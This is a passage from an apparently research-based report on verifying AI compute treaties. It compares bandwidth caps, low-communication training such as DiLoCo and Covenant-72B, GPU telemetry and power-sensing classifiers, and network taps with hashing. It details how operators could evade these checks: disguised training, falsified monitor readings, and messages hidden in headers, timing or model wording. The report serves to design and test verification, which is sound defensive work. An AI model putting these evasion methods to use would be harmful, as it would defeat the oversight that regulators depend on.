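All three limits would make conventional training impractically slow, since even three hours is about a thousand times longer than a ten-second step. They differ in how well they protect against methods that need less communication. With the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart assumed for low-communication training, the 671-billion-parameter model would need about 13 MB per second, which is 13 times the middle limit but well within the loosest one.

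Lucid Computing therefore does not rely on the cap alone. Its design is meant to stop the training of models much larger than those the pods serve. A model with 60 trillion parameters would need about 480 TB of memory during training, and a pod has 13.5 TB of its fastest memory. A single copy would have to be spread over many pods, which would need to pass activations through the slow links. A special router would also send each request to a random pod, so that a pod could not easily reach a particular other pod. Lucid Computing estimates that such a run would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as it would on an unrestricted cluster.

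That estimate does not cover training a model small enough to fit inside one pod. The company argues that the cap and the router would still prevent such a run from using many pods efficiently, but the 10,000-fold saving would weaken that argument considerably. Nobody has built the full design or tried to defeat it.

A tight limit also restricts what else the accelerators' servers may do. AI agents browse the web, run code and fetch files, which can generate much more traffic than sending tokens does. Lucid Computing would move all such activity outside the pod, so that only requests to the model and its answers cross the boundary. It calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers.

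In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed protocol, the verifier starts with a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (125 KB to 1.25 MB per second). A prover who can show an unusual need may negotiate a higher limit. The image tests suggest that honest operators would need this option, but a prover who hoped to cheat would have an incentive to overstate its needs.

### Loading a model through a slow link

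A node has to load a model's weights before it can run inference. At 16-bit precision, the weights of Llama 2 70B take up 140 GB and would need about 39 hours to pass through a link capped at 1 MB per second. The weights of the 671-billion-parameter model would need 15.5 days, the same as its gradients. In the experiment, the first inference run exceeded the 1 MB threshold while the model was loading.

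Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard this as a small problem and suggest several remedies, including looking at totals over a longer period and making exceptions for infrequent bursts. Scher and Thiergart's periodic return to full speed is one such exception. But weights and gradients are the same size, so an exception long enough to load a model is also long enough to send a set of gradients. At 400 gigabits per second, the gradients of the 671-billion-parameter model would take 27 seconds to send. If a link opened every 48 hours, nodes could train separately between openings and combine their results each time. With ten-second steps, each node would take about 17,000 steps alone, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo test. It is unclear how well training would work with such long gaps.

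The direction of traffic is a better way to distinguish loading a model from training. Loading moves data only into the node, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, whereas a node that takes part in training must also send out its results. The device could lift the cap on incoming traffic and keep the one on outgoing traffic. A new model could then arrive in under a minute, while a set of gradients would still take 15.5 days to leave at 1 MB per second.

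The parties could also place a server that the verifier trusts in front of the node. The prover would load the weights onto this server, which would check that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on. This would stop a prover from using the loading period to distribute half-trained weights. But it would also expose the weights, the prover's most valuable secret, to a machine the verifier trusts, and much of the appeal of counting bytes is that nobody has to handle such secrets.

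Some data centres have a separate storage network, over which servers read models and training data. A limit on the main network alone would leave the storage network open to training traffic. But ordinary storage traffic is heavy. Cankaya cites figures from DeepSeek's file system averaging about 3 GB per second and peaking at about 40. That average is as high as the training traffic in the July experiment, so a monitor that added storage to the other traffic would raise constant false alarms. The verifier would need a separate rule for storage, or would have to require nodes to keep their models on local disks.

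### Trusting the counter or the limiter

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company's engineers could deploy a monitor like the one in the experiment in a couple of person-weeks. But the monitor is software on the prover's own machines, so the prover could easily falsify its readings.

Their protocol asks the prover to attest that the monitor covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. In the stronger version, a security chip or a protected part of the processor supplies cryptographic evidence, which could make altered readings much harder to pass off as genuine. The evidence would not help the verifier find an extra cable, because a correctly signed count of one link contains no information about another. Their prototype left out the management networks that operators use to administer servers.

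A verifier can move the count or the cap off the server's main processor and onto a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that can run software separately from the server. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* describes one such card, the BlueField-3, which handles up to 400 gigabits per second and can isolate workloads. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering firm, built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the removable units that hold the accelerators in a rack. They take the prototype's success as a sign that interconnect limits are practical.

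If a DPU enforces the limit, the prover can't defeat it just by changing the software on the server. But the prover still physically holds the card and could try to replace its software or install a second card. A DPU also controls only the traffic that passes through it. In racks where NVLink joins the trays directly, accelerators can exchange gradients without using the network card, so the verifier would have to treat the whole rack as one node.

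The limiter can also be a separate device on the cable. Lucid Computing suggests that the prover and verifier could each build one and connect the two in series. Since data must pass through both, the slower device sets the speed, and the verifier's limiter works even if the prover has rigged its own. The prover can encrypt everything before it reaches the verifier's device, because a limiter doesn't need to read the data.

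Neither side could be sure that the other's device had no hidden functions. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes research in which a malicious change to a chip altered only the impurities in the silicon, added no circuits, and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists tried for three decades, without success, to build electronics that rival states could both trust.

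Cankaya's alternative is to monitor what goes into and out of a device instead of certifying its insides. On an optical cable, a splitter can divert a little of the light to a second device without altering the data. Cankaya proposes this for network taps, but it would also work for a limiter. Each party could use its own equipment to count the bytes entering and leaving the limiter, and would detect it if the limiter let too much through.

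Scher and Thiergart rely on cameras and physical inspection instead. Standard Ethernet cables alone would not be slow enough, since they usually carry at least 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times the proposed cap. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio transmitters. One as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, could be enough for distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing would open the servers at least once to look for undeclared wireless parts.

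The chips in a Fixed Set would have fast links only to one another, so they would need no switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise treats the fast links between accelerators as an important point for verification and enforcement. A restriction in the chip would be harder to undo than one in the network, because a state that left the agreement could flip its switches and resume large-scale training almost at once.

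The same permanence makes the size of the group difficult to choose. Scher and Thiergart estimated that serving some of the best models of 2024 would take at least around ten chips, and that serving them efficiently might take about 128. If the group is too small, it can't serve later, larger models efficiently, but if it is too large, a prover could train substantial models inside it.

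## Cases where training and inference produce similar traffic

The wide gap between training and inference traffic exists because machines in a training run conventionally exchange full gradients at every step. Developers can narrow this gap by exchanging updates rarely, compressing them, training only a few of the weights, or keeping a whole run inside one boundary. Inference traffic also becomes much heavier when machines send each other stored intermediate results instead of tokens.

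### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for M groups of accelerators, called learners, which all start with the same weights, θ.

1. Each learner trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps. No gradients pass between learners during this time.
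2. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, takes the place of a gradient.
3. The learners average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
4. A second optimiser applies the average to the old weights θ, with some momentum from earlier rounds. All learners then hold the same weights again and start the next round.

The differences are as large as the model, but they cross the network only once every H steps. The average traffic in each direction is therefore about:

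update size ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

For the 671-billion-parameter model, with 500 steps between exchanges and 10 seconds per step, this gives:

1.342 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (500 × 10 seconds) ≈ 268 MB per second

That is 500 times less than conventional training needs, but almost 190 times more than the 1.4 MB per second a 72-GPU node needs for inference.

Suppose a device enforces a hard cap of 1 MB per second. An 8-billion-parameter model has a 16 GB update at two bytes per value, so one exchange takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The 500 steps before it would take only 1.4 hours at ten seconds per step. The update for the 671-billion-parameter model would take 15.5 days to send, so without compression, learners would have to train alone for about 134,000 steps at a time to stay under the cap.

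In Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, learners keep training while their updates are in transit, so the accelerators need not stand idle during an exchange. Douillard and colleagues report little change in quality when the delay is a small number of steps, which is far shorter than two weeks.

### The DiLoCo run of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways on their two-node cluster. The baseline run split the model across both nodes and synchronised at every step. In the DiLoCo run, each node kept its own copy of the model, and the nodes averaged their copies every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. It also changed from a steady 2 GB per second to bursts of roughly 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second, with no traffic between them.

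The monitor still caught the run easily, because each burst was at least 150 times the threshold of 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a naive attempt at evasion, and the result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle a more careful one. Plain DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H but leaves the peak unchanged, since the whole update still moves at once. Streaming DiLoCo also lowers the peak, by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times.

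To stay below both thresholds, a run of this kind would have to shrink its updates as well as spread them out. A 16 GB update spread evenly over 500 ten-second steps comes to 3.2 MB per second, which is above both the rate threshold and the hourly threshold.

### Compressed updates

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained together over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and trained alone for 30 steps before uploading a compressed update.

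The compression method cuts the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its approximate value and 12 bits for its position. The participant's machine saves whatever it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes get through eventually. One update comes to:

72 × 10⁹ × (64 ÷ 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 2 GB

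At two bytes per value, the full update would be 144 GB, or 73 times as much. Lidin and colleagues report a reduction of more than 146-fold, which fits a comparison with four-byte values.

*Covenant-72B* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, reports that each round took roughly 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. Each participant therefore uploaded about 1.6 MB per second on average. Eight GPUs serving customers at the high DeepSeek-R1 rate would send 160 KB per second, about a tenth as much. The run would still have set off both of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarms, but it would have exceeded their thresholds by less than a factor of three, and a longer interval between exchanges would have brought it below them.

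Participants received far more than they sent, because each one downloaded the updates of all the others that the system had selected for the round. With ten contributors, each participant would download 18 GB per round, or about 14 MB per second. Lifting the cap on incoming traffic so that models can load quickly would therefore remove the tighter constraint on a protocol like this one.

The resulting model was competitive with older ones. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on several other tests, however, and Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in their data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the Covenant run used about an eightieth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

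The next table applies these savings to the 671-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps.

| Activity | Average outgoing traffic |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 134 GB per second |
| Exchange every 500 steps, no compression | 268 MB per second |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed as for Covenant-72B | 61 MB per second |
| Exchange every 500 steps, compressed as for Covenant-72B | 3.7 MB per second |
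| Inference on 72 GPUs | 1.4 MB per second |

The fourth row is an extrapolation that combines the compression from one experiment with the interval from another, for a model more than nine times larger than the model in either. If the combination worked, training would send less than three times as much data as inference, and traffic volume would hardly distinguish the two. The roughly 37,000-fold reduction would also exceed the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Their cap of 125 KB per second would still slow such a run about thirtyfold, while a cap of 125 MB per second would not slow it at all.

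Much of the research on these methods has goals unrelated to evading limits. Douillard and colleagues' Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, is meant to keep a training run going when hardware fails. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight independent learners, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop failed machines and continue. In real training runs, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, and a 5-billion-parameter model needed a hundredth of the bandwidth. The system exchanges one of 24 fragments at every step, so its traffic is also fairly even.

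Developers have a further reason to train across distant sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that it is hard to secure 10 gigawatts of power in one place. Methods for reducing communication between sites therefore keep improving, sometimes only slightly. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which adjusts the interval between exchanges as training proceeds, reports 27% less frequent communication than DiLoCo in pretraining.

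### The cost of training over slow links

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how much a slow connection hinders a determined developer. The developer wants to avoid a treaty that requires registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 GPUs. It spreads its hardware over many sites below that limit, joins them by ordinary internet connections and trains for up to two years.

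Rahman multiplies the computation that the chips perform by an efficiency factor, which is the product of several losses. These come from training alone for many steps, from compression, and from averaging copies that have diverged. The loss from averaging is usually the largest, and leaves between 15% and 90% of the useful computation. Runs that split one model across several sites have a further loss from compressing activations.

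The table shows the cheapest hardware that reaches 10²⁵ operations, counted after these losses.

| Connection per site | In megabytes per second | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 125 | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 12.5 | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 3.75 | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 1.25 | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

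Rahman estimates that distributed training at 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as training in one place. At 1 gigabit per second, the cap that Lucid Computing recommends, it would then cost modestly more than training in a single cluster. At 10 megabits per second, the top of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's default range, the cost is about 90 times higher than at 100 megabits per second.

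Rahman rates bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring among the weakest countermeasures, and prefers chip registries, whistleblower programmes and limits on the total memory of unregistered clusters. Regulators could not keep fast broadband from every building that might hide a few servers, and the training runs need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American household. Operators would also encrypt the traffic and could give it almost any pattern. These objections apply to hidden sites. In a known data centre, the verifier can put a limiter on the cable, and Rahman's figures are a reason to set the limit low.

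The simulation extrapolates well beyond the available evidence. Its main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and Rahman extends them by a factor of up to 300 in model size and 250 in the number of copies. A run may also produce a worse model than an efficient run with the same number of operations. Small sites have too little memory for a very large model, so developers would have to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. In one scenario, $3.8 billion of hardware performs 10²⁶ useful operations, but an efficient run could produce an equally good model with about a fifth as many operations.

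### Reinforcement learning and LoRA

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts, which is inference. An operator can run this inference on some nodes and calculate the updates on others. The inference nodes then send out tokens, as they would if they were serving customers.

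In reinforcement learning, the nodes that write the attempts need new weights from time to time, and an outgoing cap may help here. The weights must leave the node that calculated them, so the cap would delay each full update as much as it delays a set of gradients. But if one node both writes the attempts and updates the weights, none of this traffic crosses the boundary. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave to future work the question of whether reinforcement learning under a bandwidth limit could produce large gains in capability. Rahman considers reinforcement learning easier to distribute than pretraining.

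LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, shrinks the updates themselves. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a frozen table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the addition is the product of two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns:

W + B·A

Only B and A change, so the number of trained values falls from d × k to r × (d + k). If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, it falls from 67 million to 262,000, a factor of 256. At the same ratio, an update to a 671-billion-parameter model would be about 5.2 GB and could cross a 1 MB-per-second link in an hour and a half. With an exchange every 500 ten-second steps, traffic would average about 1.05 MB per second, less than the 72-GPU node's inference traffic.

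LoRA restricts how a model can change, and developers mostly use it to adapt existing models. It is therefore a bigger problem for rules on fine-tuning than for a ban on new frontier models. Some proposals contain both. For example, the treaty draft that Rahman examines would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list pretraining with LoRA among the possibilities that still need study.

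### Training that fits inside the boundary

As manufacturers connect more accelerators with fast links, a prover can do more training inside one node, where no cap can limit it. The following estimates use Rahman's figures for three standard systems and assume that training runs at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

| System | Accelerators | Memory | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
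|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 13.8 TB | 6 months | 4.9 years |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | 4 months | 3.4 years |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 851 TB | 7 days | 70 days |

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The Google pod could repeat that run in about nine months without sending gradients outside the pod, while the Nvidia rack would need nearly 19 years. Leaving aside activations, the rack's 13.8 TB of memory could hold about 1.7 trillion parameters at eight bytes each, the ratio in Lucid Computing's estimate, so memory is not the obstacle.

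The rack's slowness offers less protection as algorithms improve. Rahman cites an estimate that pretraining algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about two years, and the rack could train it in six months. Under a treaty that slowed software progress to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, the same reduction would take nearly six years. A data centre with a thousand such racks could also run a thousand separate experiments at once, and a cap on traffic between racks would barely affect them.

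### Inference that moves large caches

An honest operator running inference can also have a busy link. When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates numbers called keys and values for each token, and it needs them again for every later token. Inference software stores them in a KV cache. Some operators use one group of machines to read prompts and another to write answers, so the first group has to send its cache to the second.

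The cache is far larger than the text. Covenant-72B has 80 layers and stores eight keys and eight values per layer for each token, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 KB

The token itself needs two bytes. Scher and Thiergart used a rate of 5,000 input tokens per second for 16 GPUs. At that rate, transferring the cache would produce about 1.6 GB of traffic per second, close to the training traffic in the July experiment. Other model designs have much smaller caches, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave 16 MB per second.

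The parties could draw the boundary around both groups of machines, so that only tokens cross it. Cankaya's 256-GPU unit, with some servers for reading and others for writing, is arranged this way. But the larger boundary gives a prover more room to train inside it. Alternatively, the verifier could use the direction of the traffic, as with model loading, since the cache moves only from the reading machines to the writing machines. Limiting traffic in the other direction would obstruct training between the two groups without affecting the cache transfer.

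### Telemetry from inside the GPU

Other measurements can reveal what accelerators are doing without recording any data, and some work inside the boundary. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, taken once a second. The readings include power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic on the GPU's connection to its server.

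A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, learned to recognise training from 1,404 recorded runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in all. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it labelled about 3% of the non-training work as training. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that only served customers, that would mean some 3,000 false flags in each 30-second window. A verifier could reduce false flags by raising the threshold or waiting for repeated flags, but would then miss or delay some detections.

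Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training using 20 families of methods, improving the classifier after each of five rounds. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family out of its examples and measured how well it detected that family. Detection was lowest, at 43% to 87%, for disguises that the evader designed with knowledge of the classifier's internal workings. The classifier caught all disguised training when it had examples of the disguise. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which is the more important case for large models.

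Distinguishing training from inference by energy use should remain possible because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore uses roughly three times the energy of only reading it. The prover can spread this energy use over time by training more slowly, but cannot avoid it.

All these results depend on genuine readings, but a prover who controls the server could falsify the readings as easily as byte counts. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need tamper-resistant counters, a signed channel to the verifier and protection for the monitoring software, so the difficulty shifts from classifying workloads to building secure hardware.

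### Measuring power from outside

A verifier can avoid relying on the prover's software by putting its own sensor on the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the GPU updates the weights, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

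Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier was trained without examples of the disguise being tested. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth, a disguised form of LoRA, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule to deal with that disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet.

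Fitting a coil to every GPU in a large data centre would be a huge task. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on the supply to a whole facility. Because the GPUs in a conventional training run compute and communicate in step, the facility's power rises and falls about once a second. The paper's method follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

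No measurements from a real facility support these figures yet. The method detects a shared rhythm rather than training itself, and low-communication training could weaken that rhythm. Learners that rarely exchange updates do not need to stay synchronized, and in Decoupled DiLoCo each runs at its own speed. Their separate cycles would partly cancel out in the readings of the facility's meter. That meter might therefore be least effective at detecting the same training methods that a traffic count misses, though meters on individual racks could still detect each learner's rhythm.

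Another approach uses recordings of permitted work and needs no examples of training. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the verifier records one GPU's supply current during declared inference and idle periods, and later flags any current that looks different. The monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes in a test day, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the prover secretly trains while the verifier is making the reference recordings, the monitor can learn to accept training, with no sign that anything is wrong. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters.

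*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a GPU is busy without trusting the server or the GPU. A verifier sends the GPU computing puzzles and times the answers, which tend to arrive late if the GPU is doing other work. The delays can indicate that other work is running, but they reveal little about what kind.

Telemetry and power sensors are most useful for detecting training inside a boundary, which traffic counts cannot measure. They also help with transfers of large caches, since a GPU that sends a cache is still doing inference. They help less with reinforcement learning, because the GPUs that generate attempts are doing inference, and only sensors on the GPUs that update the weights would detect training. If a treaty permits small training runs, the verifier would also have to add up the GPU-hours spent on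 training, and would still need some way to tell many small permitted runs from one large forbidden one.

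## Recording the traffic: network taps and hashes

Byte counts and power readings can suggest that a GPU is serving customers, but they reveal little about which model it runs or what it produces. To check either, the verifier needs a record of the data itself, which a network tap can create. In most designs, the prover keeps the data and the verifier receives only hashes of it.

### One request through a tap

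Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question and the model replies with 120 tokens. In the kind of scheme that Cankaya outlines, the traffic goes through these steps:

1. The tap copies the signal while the original travels on to its destination.
2. The tap finds where each packet's headers end and its payload begins. The payload is the prompt or a piece of the answer. The headers hold the addresses, sequence numbers and other details that network equipment uses to deliver it.
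3. The tap notes the time.
4. It computes a hash of the payload.
5. It signs the hash and the timestamp with its own key and sends them to the verifier.
6. The prover stores the prompt and the answer.

Weeks later, the verifier may pick one of the hashes, and the prover must then send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

The tap separates headers from payload because operators rarely keep headers, which contain random numbers. If the tap hashed whole packets, the prover could reproduce a hash only by storing all those numbers. The verifier could store the headers instead, but Cankaya estimates that this would roughly triple the size of its log.

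One hash can cover many packets. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each token travels in its own packet and each hash covers 150 packets. The first hash covers all of a 120-token answer and the first 30 packets of a 70-token answer to another user. The prover has to record which parts of which answers went into each hash. Larger groups leave fewer hashes to store but more computation to rerun when the verifier picks one, so checking a single hash of a month's traffic would mean rerunning a month's computation.

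Cankaya points out that hashes could mismatch because the prover cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, so the parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches.

### Passive and active taps

A passive tap on an optical cable is a splitter. It adds no delay, but it weakens the signal. Diverting 10% of the light weakens the live link's signal by about half a decibel, plus up to 0.3 decibels for splices and imperfections, and fast links can tolerate little loss.

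Cankaya calculates that single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core and suits longer distances, can usually tolerate a split of 5% or 10%, but the cheaper multimode fibre that many operators use over short distances mostly cannot. Even single-mode links would become somewhat less reliable. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already receive weak signals, and Cankaya expects a 10% split to cause noticeably more failures across a large site.

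An active tap receives the traffic and sends it out again, so it can delay packets and rewrite their headers. A delay of a few milliseconds makes little difference to a customer, because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. But accelerators that share a model cannot wait that long for each other. An active tap that fails also cuts the link, and Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day through such a link. Active taps therefore suit the edge of a site, and passive taps suit the faster links inside it.

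### Messages hidden in headers and timing

If the hashes cover only payloads, a prover could use the rest of each packet to smuggle out the results of secret work. For example, a machine that opens a connection chooses a port number from about 28,000 possibilities. That choice can carry almost 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, this would be about 160 MB a day, enough for 80 million tokens at two bytes each.

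Sequence numbers, padding and packet timing offer similar opportunities. Cankaya and colleagues are most concerned about the order in which packets leave. The prover controls all the outgoing connections, so it can encode a message in how it interleaves packets for different customers.

A content-based scheme therefore has to clean the headers and timing as well as record the payload. A bandwidth cap requires much less cleaning, because header bytes count toward the cap too.

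### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues designed a "Secure Gateway Device" to clean and hash everything that enters or leaves a site. Outgoing packets first reach an active warden, which overwrites every header field that the prover could use to hide a message. The warden can set padding to zero, but other fields must stay unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess a connection's sequence numbers might hijack the connection. The warden fills these fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that it can direct replies to the right place.

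A party that supplied the random numbers alone could hide a message in them, so both parties take part in a coin-flip protocol. Each party's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is. The devices prepare a large stock of these results in advance, and the warden must use them in order, so nobody can choose among them.

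The gateway then holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, for instance every 10 milliseconds. Each connection gets a set number of packets per release, in a set order. With this schedule in place, the prover can still send signals by opening and closing connections, but far more slowly.

The verifier trusts the processor that computes the hashes. The prover does not have to, because an optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends to the verifier. The prover has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and would notice if the processor were leaking anything else. The hashes also pass through a device that the prover controls, which evens out their timing so that the processor cannot use it to signal. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device has not altered the hashes.

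The parties therefore need to agree only on splitters and other simple optical parts, which they can inspect. As a safeguard for the verifier, Cankaya would also have several very simple processors from separate supply chains compute each hash, and the system would compare their results.

Speed should not be a fundamental obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the warden in Python, and their simulation handled only 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs could send out 320 gigabits per second. But earlier researchers built wardens from network switches that worked at 100 gigabits per second, and a site could use several.

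The more serious weakness is that the gateway must be the only way for data to leave the building, and only guards, sensors and inspections can ensure that. Cleaning the headers also does not change the model's answers, so a prover could still hide messages in their wording.

### Three places to tap

The costs in the table are Cankaya's estimates, as shares of the data centre's total cost. They cover materials but not the physical security that would keep a prover from routing cables around the taps.

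| Place | What passes | What the taps would record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site edge | Prompts, answers and administrators' commands | Hashes of everything, or the full data | Under 0.01% |
| Storage links | Models, training data and saved checkpoints | Hashes of everything | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Links between accelerators | Gradients, activations and KV caches | Random samples | 0.2% to 1.5% |

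Recording traffic at the site edge is cheap because little data crosses it. Cankaya priced a system for 200,000 GPUs that could handle 100 times the expected inference traffic. It would need about 300 optical transceivers and 150 FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The parts would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size.

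Network taps inside the site give the verifier another chance to catch secret work that taps at the edge miss. Edge taps could in principle be enough, because instructions for secret work have to enter the site and the results have to leave, but some hidden messages will probably get through.

Taps on storage links can record which models the servers load, which data they train on and when they save their progress. They would also cover the storage network, which a bandwidth limit on the main network does not restrict. For a unit of 256 GPUs costing about $12 million, the processors and optics would cost between $35,000 and $60,000 at Cankaya's prices. If the fibre is unsuitable for splitting, new transceivers would add about $40,000, or 0.3% of the unit's cost. These taps would not detect misuse of a declared model that is already in the accelerators' memory.

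Links between accelerators carry far too much traffic to store. The links that join one 256-GPU unit to others can carry about 205 terabits per second, counting both directions. Cankaya would put a splitter on every link but connect only one splitter at a time, chosen at random, to a processor that records about 0.01% of the traffic. This would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's cost. The estimate rises towards 1.5% for links deeper inside the unit, where operators would often have to replace transceivers.

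Even a small sample can be informative, because a captured piece of a gradient depends on all the training examples in its batch and is therefore practically unique. The verifier can compare it with a rerun of the declared training. The prover would have to label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, or the verifier would have to search the rerun's enormous number of intermediate results for a match.

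Hashes work less well here than at the edge. The prover cannot store all its gradients, and a rerun may not reproduce them bit for bit, which matching a hash requires. Cankaya suggests that the taps may have to keep the samples rather than hashes of them, in which case the prover would have to worry about who could read the samples.

The supply of optical selectors is another constraint. Cankaya cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15 million H100s in early 2026. A worldwide treaty would need about 58,600 selectors, one for every 256 H100 equivalents. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and one forecast put 2029 production at just over 50,000. Cankaya therefore expects a treaty to start with the site edge, add storage links within about a year, and take several years to cover the links between accelerators.

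### Copper racks and very large pods

Optical splitters don't work on copper cables, which carry most of the traffic inside modern racks. A tap on copper has to convert the electrical signal into data and then rebuild the signal. One option is to modify the rack's switch chip to copy some of the traffic, which only the manufacturer can do. Another is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up electrical signals, and have it send out a copy. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and their makers would have to add the extra output. Cankaya expects either option to be expensive and to take at least a year before production could begin.

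The gap is likely to widen as racks grow. Nvidia's copper-linked racks hold 72 GPUs today, and the company plans a version called NVL576. Cankaya judges that one such rack could pretrain a model as capable as the frontier models of early 2026. None of the traffic between its accelerators would pass through an optical tap.

Google's pods, which contain thousands of TPUs, are hard to tap for a different reason. Many of their links are optical, but each fibre carries light of the same wavelength in both directions. A tap would have to separate the two directions, which loses some of the light, and Google's optical switches already use up much of the light the links can spare. Without new types of tap, the verifier would have to rely on tapping a pod's storage links and its connection to the outside world. Taps on the storage links might detect a large training run inside the pod, because the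 run would have to read training data and save checkpoints.

### Encrypted traffic

The hash of an encrypted message still commits the prover to that message, but nobody can rerun the work without the key. The parties can avoid this problem at the site edge by placing the tap behind the gateway where the operator decrypts incoming traffic.

If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the site, it usually holds the keys. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the prover store these keys with the data and give each one to the secure facility after its session has ended and the key is no longer in use. A prover free to choose the keys might hide messages in them, so the parties might have to generate them with the same coin-flip protocol they use for the header fields.

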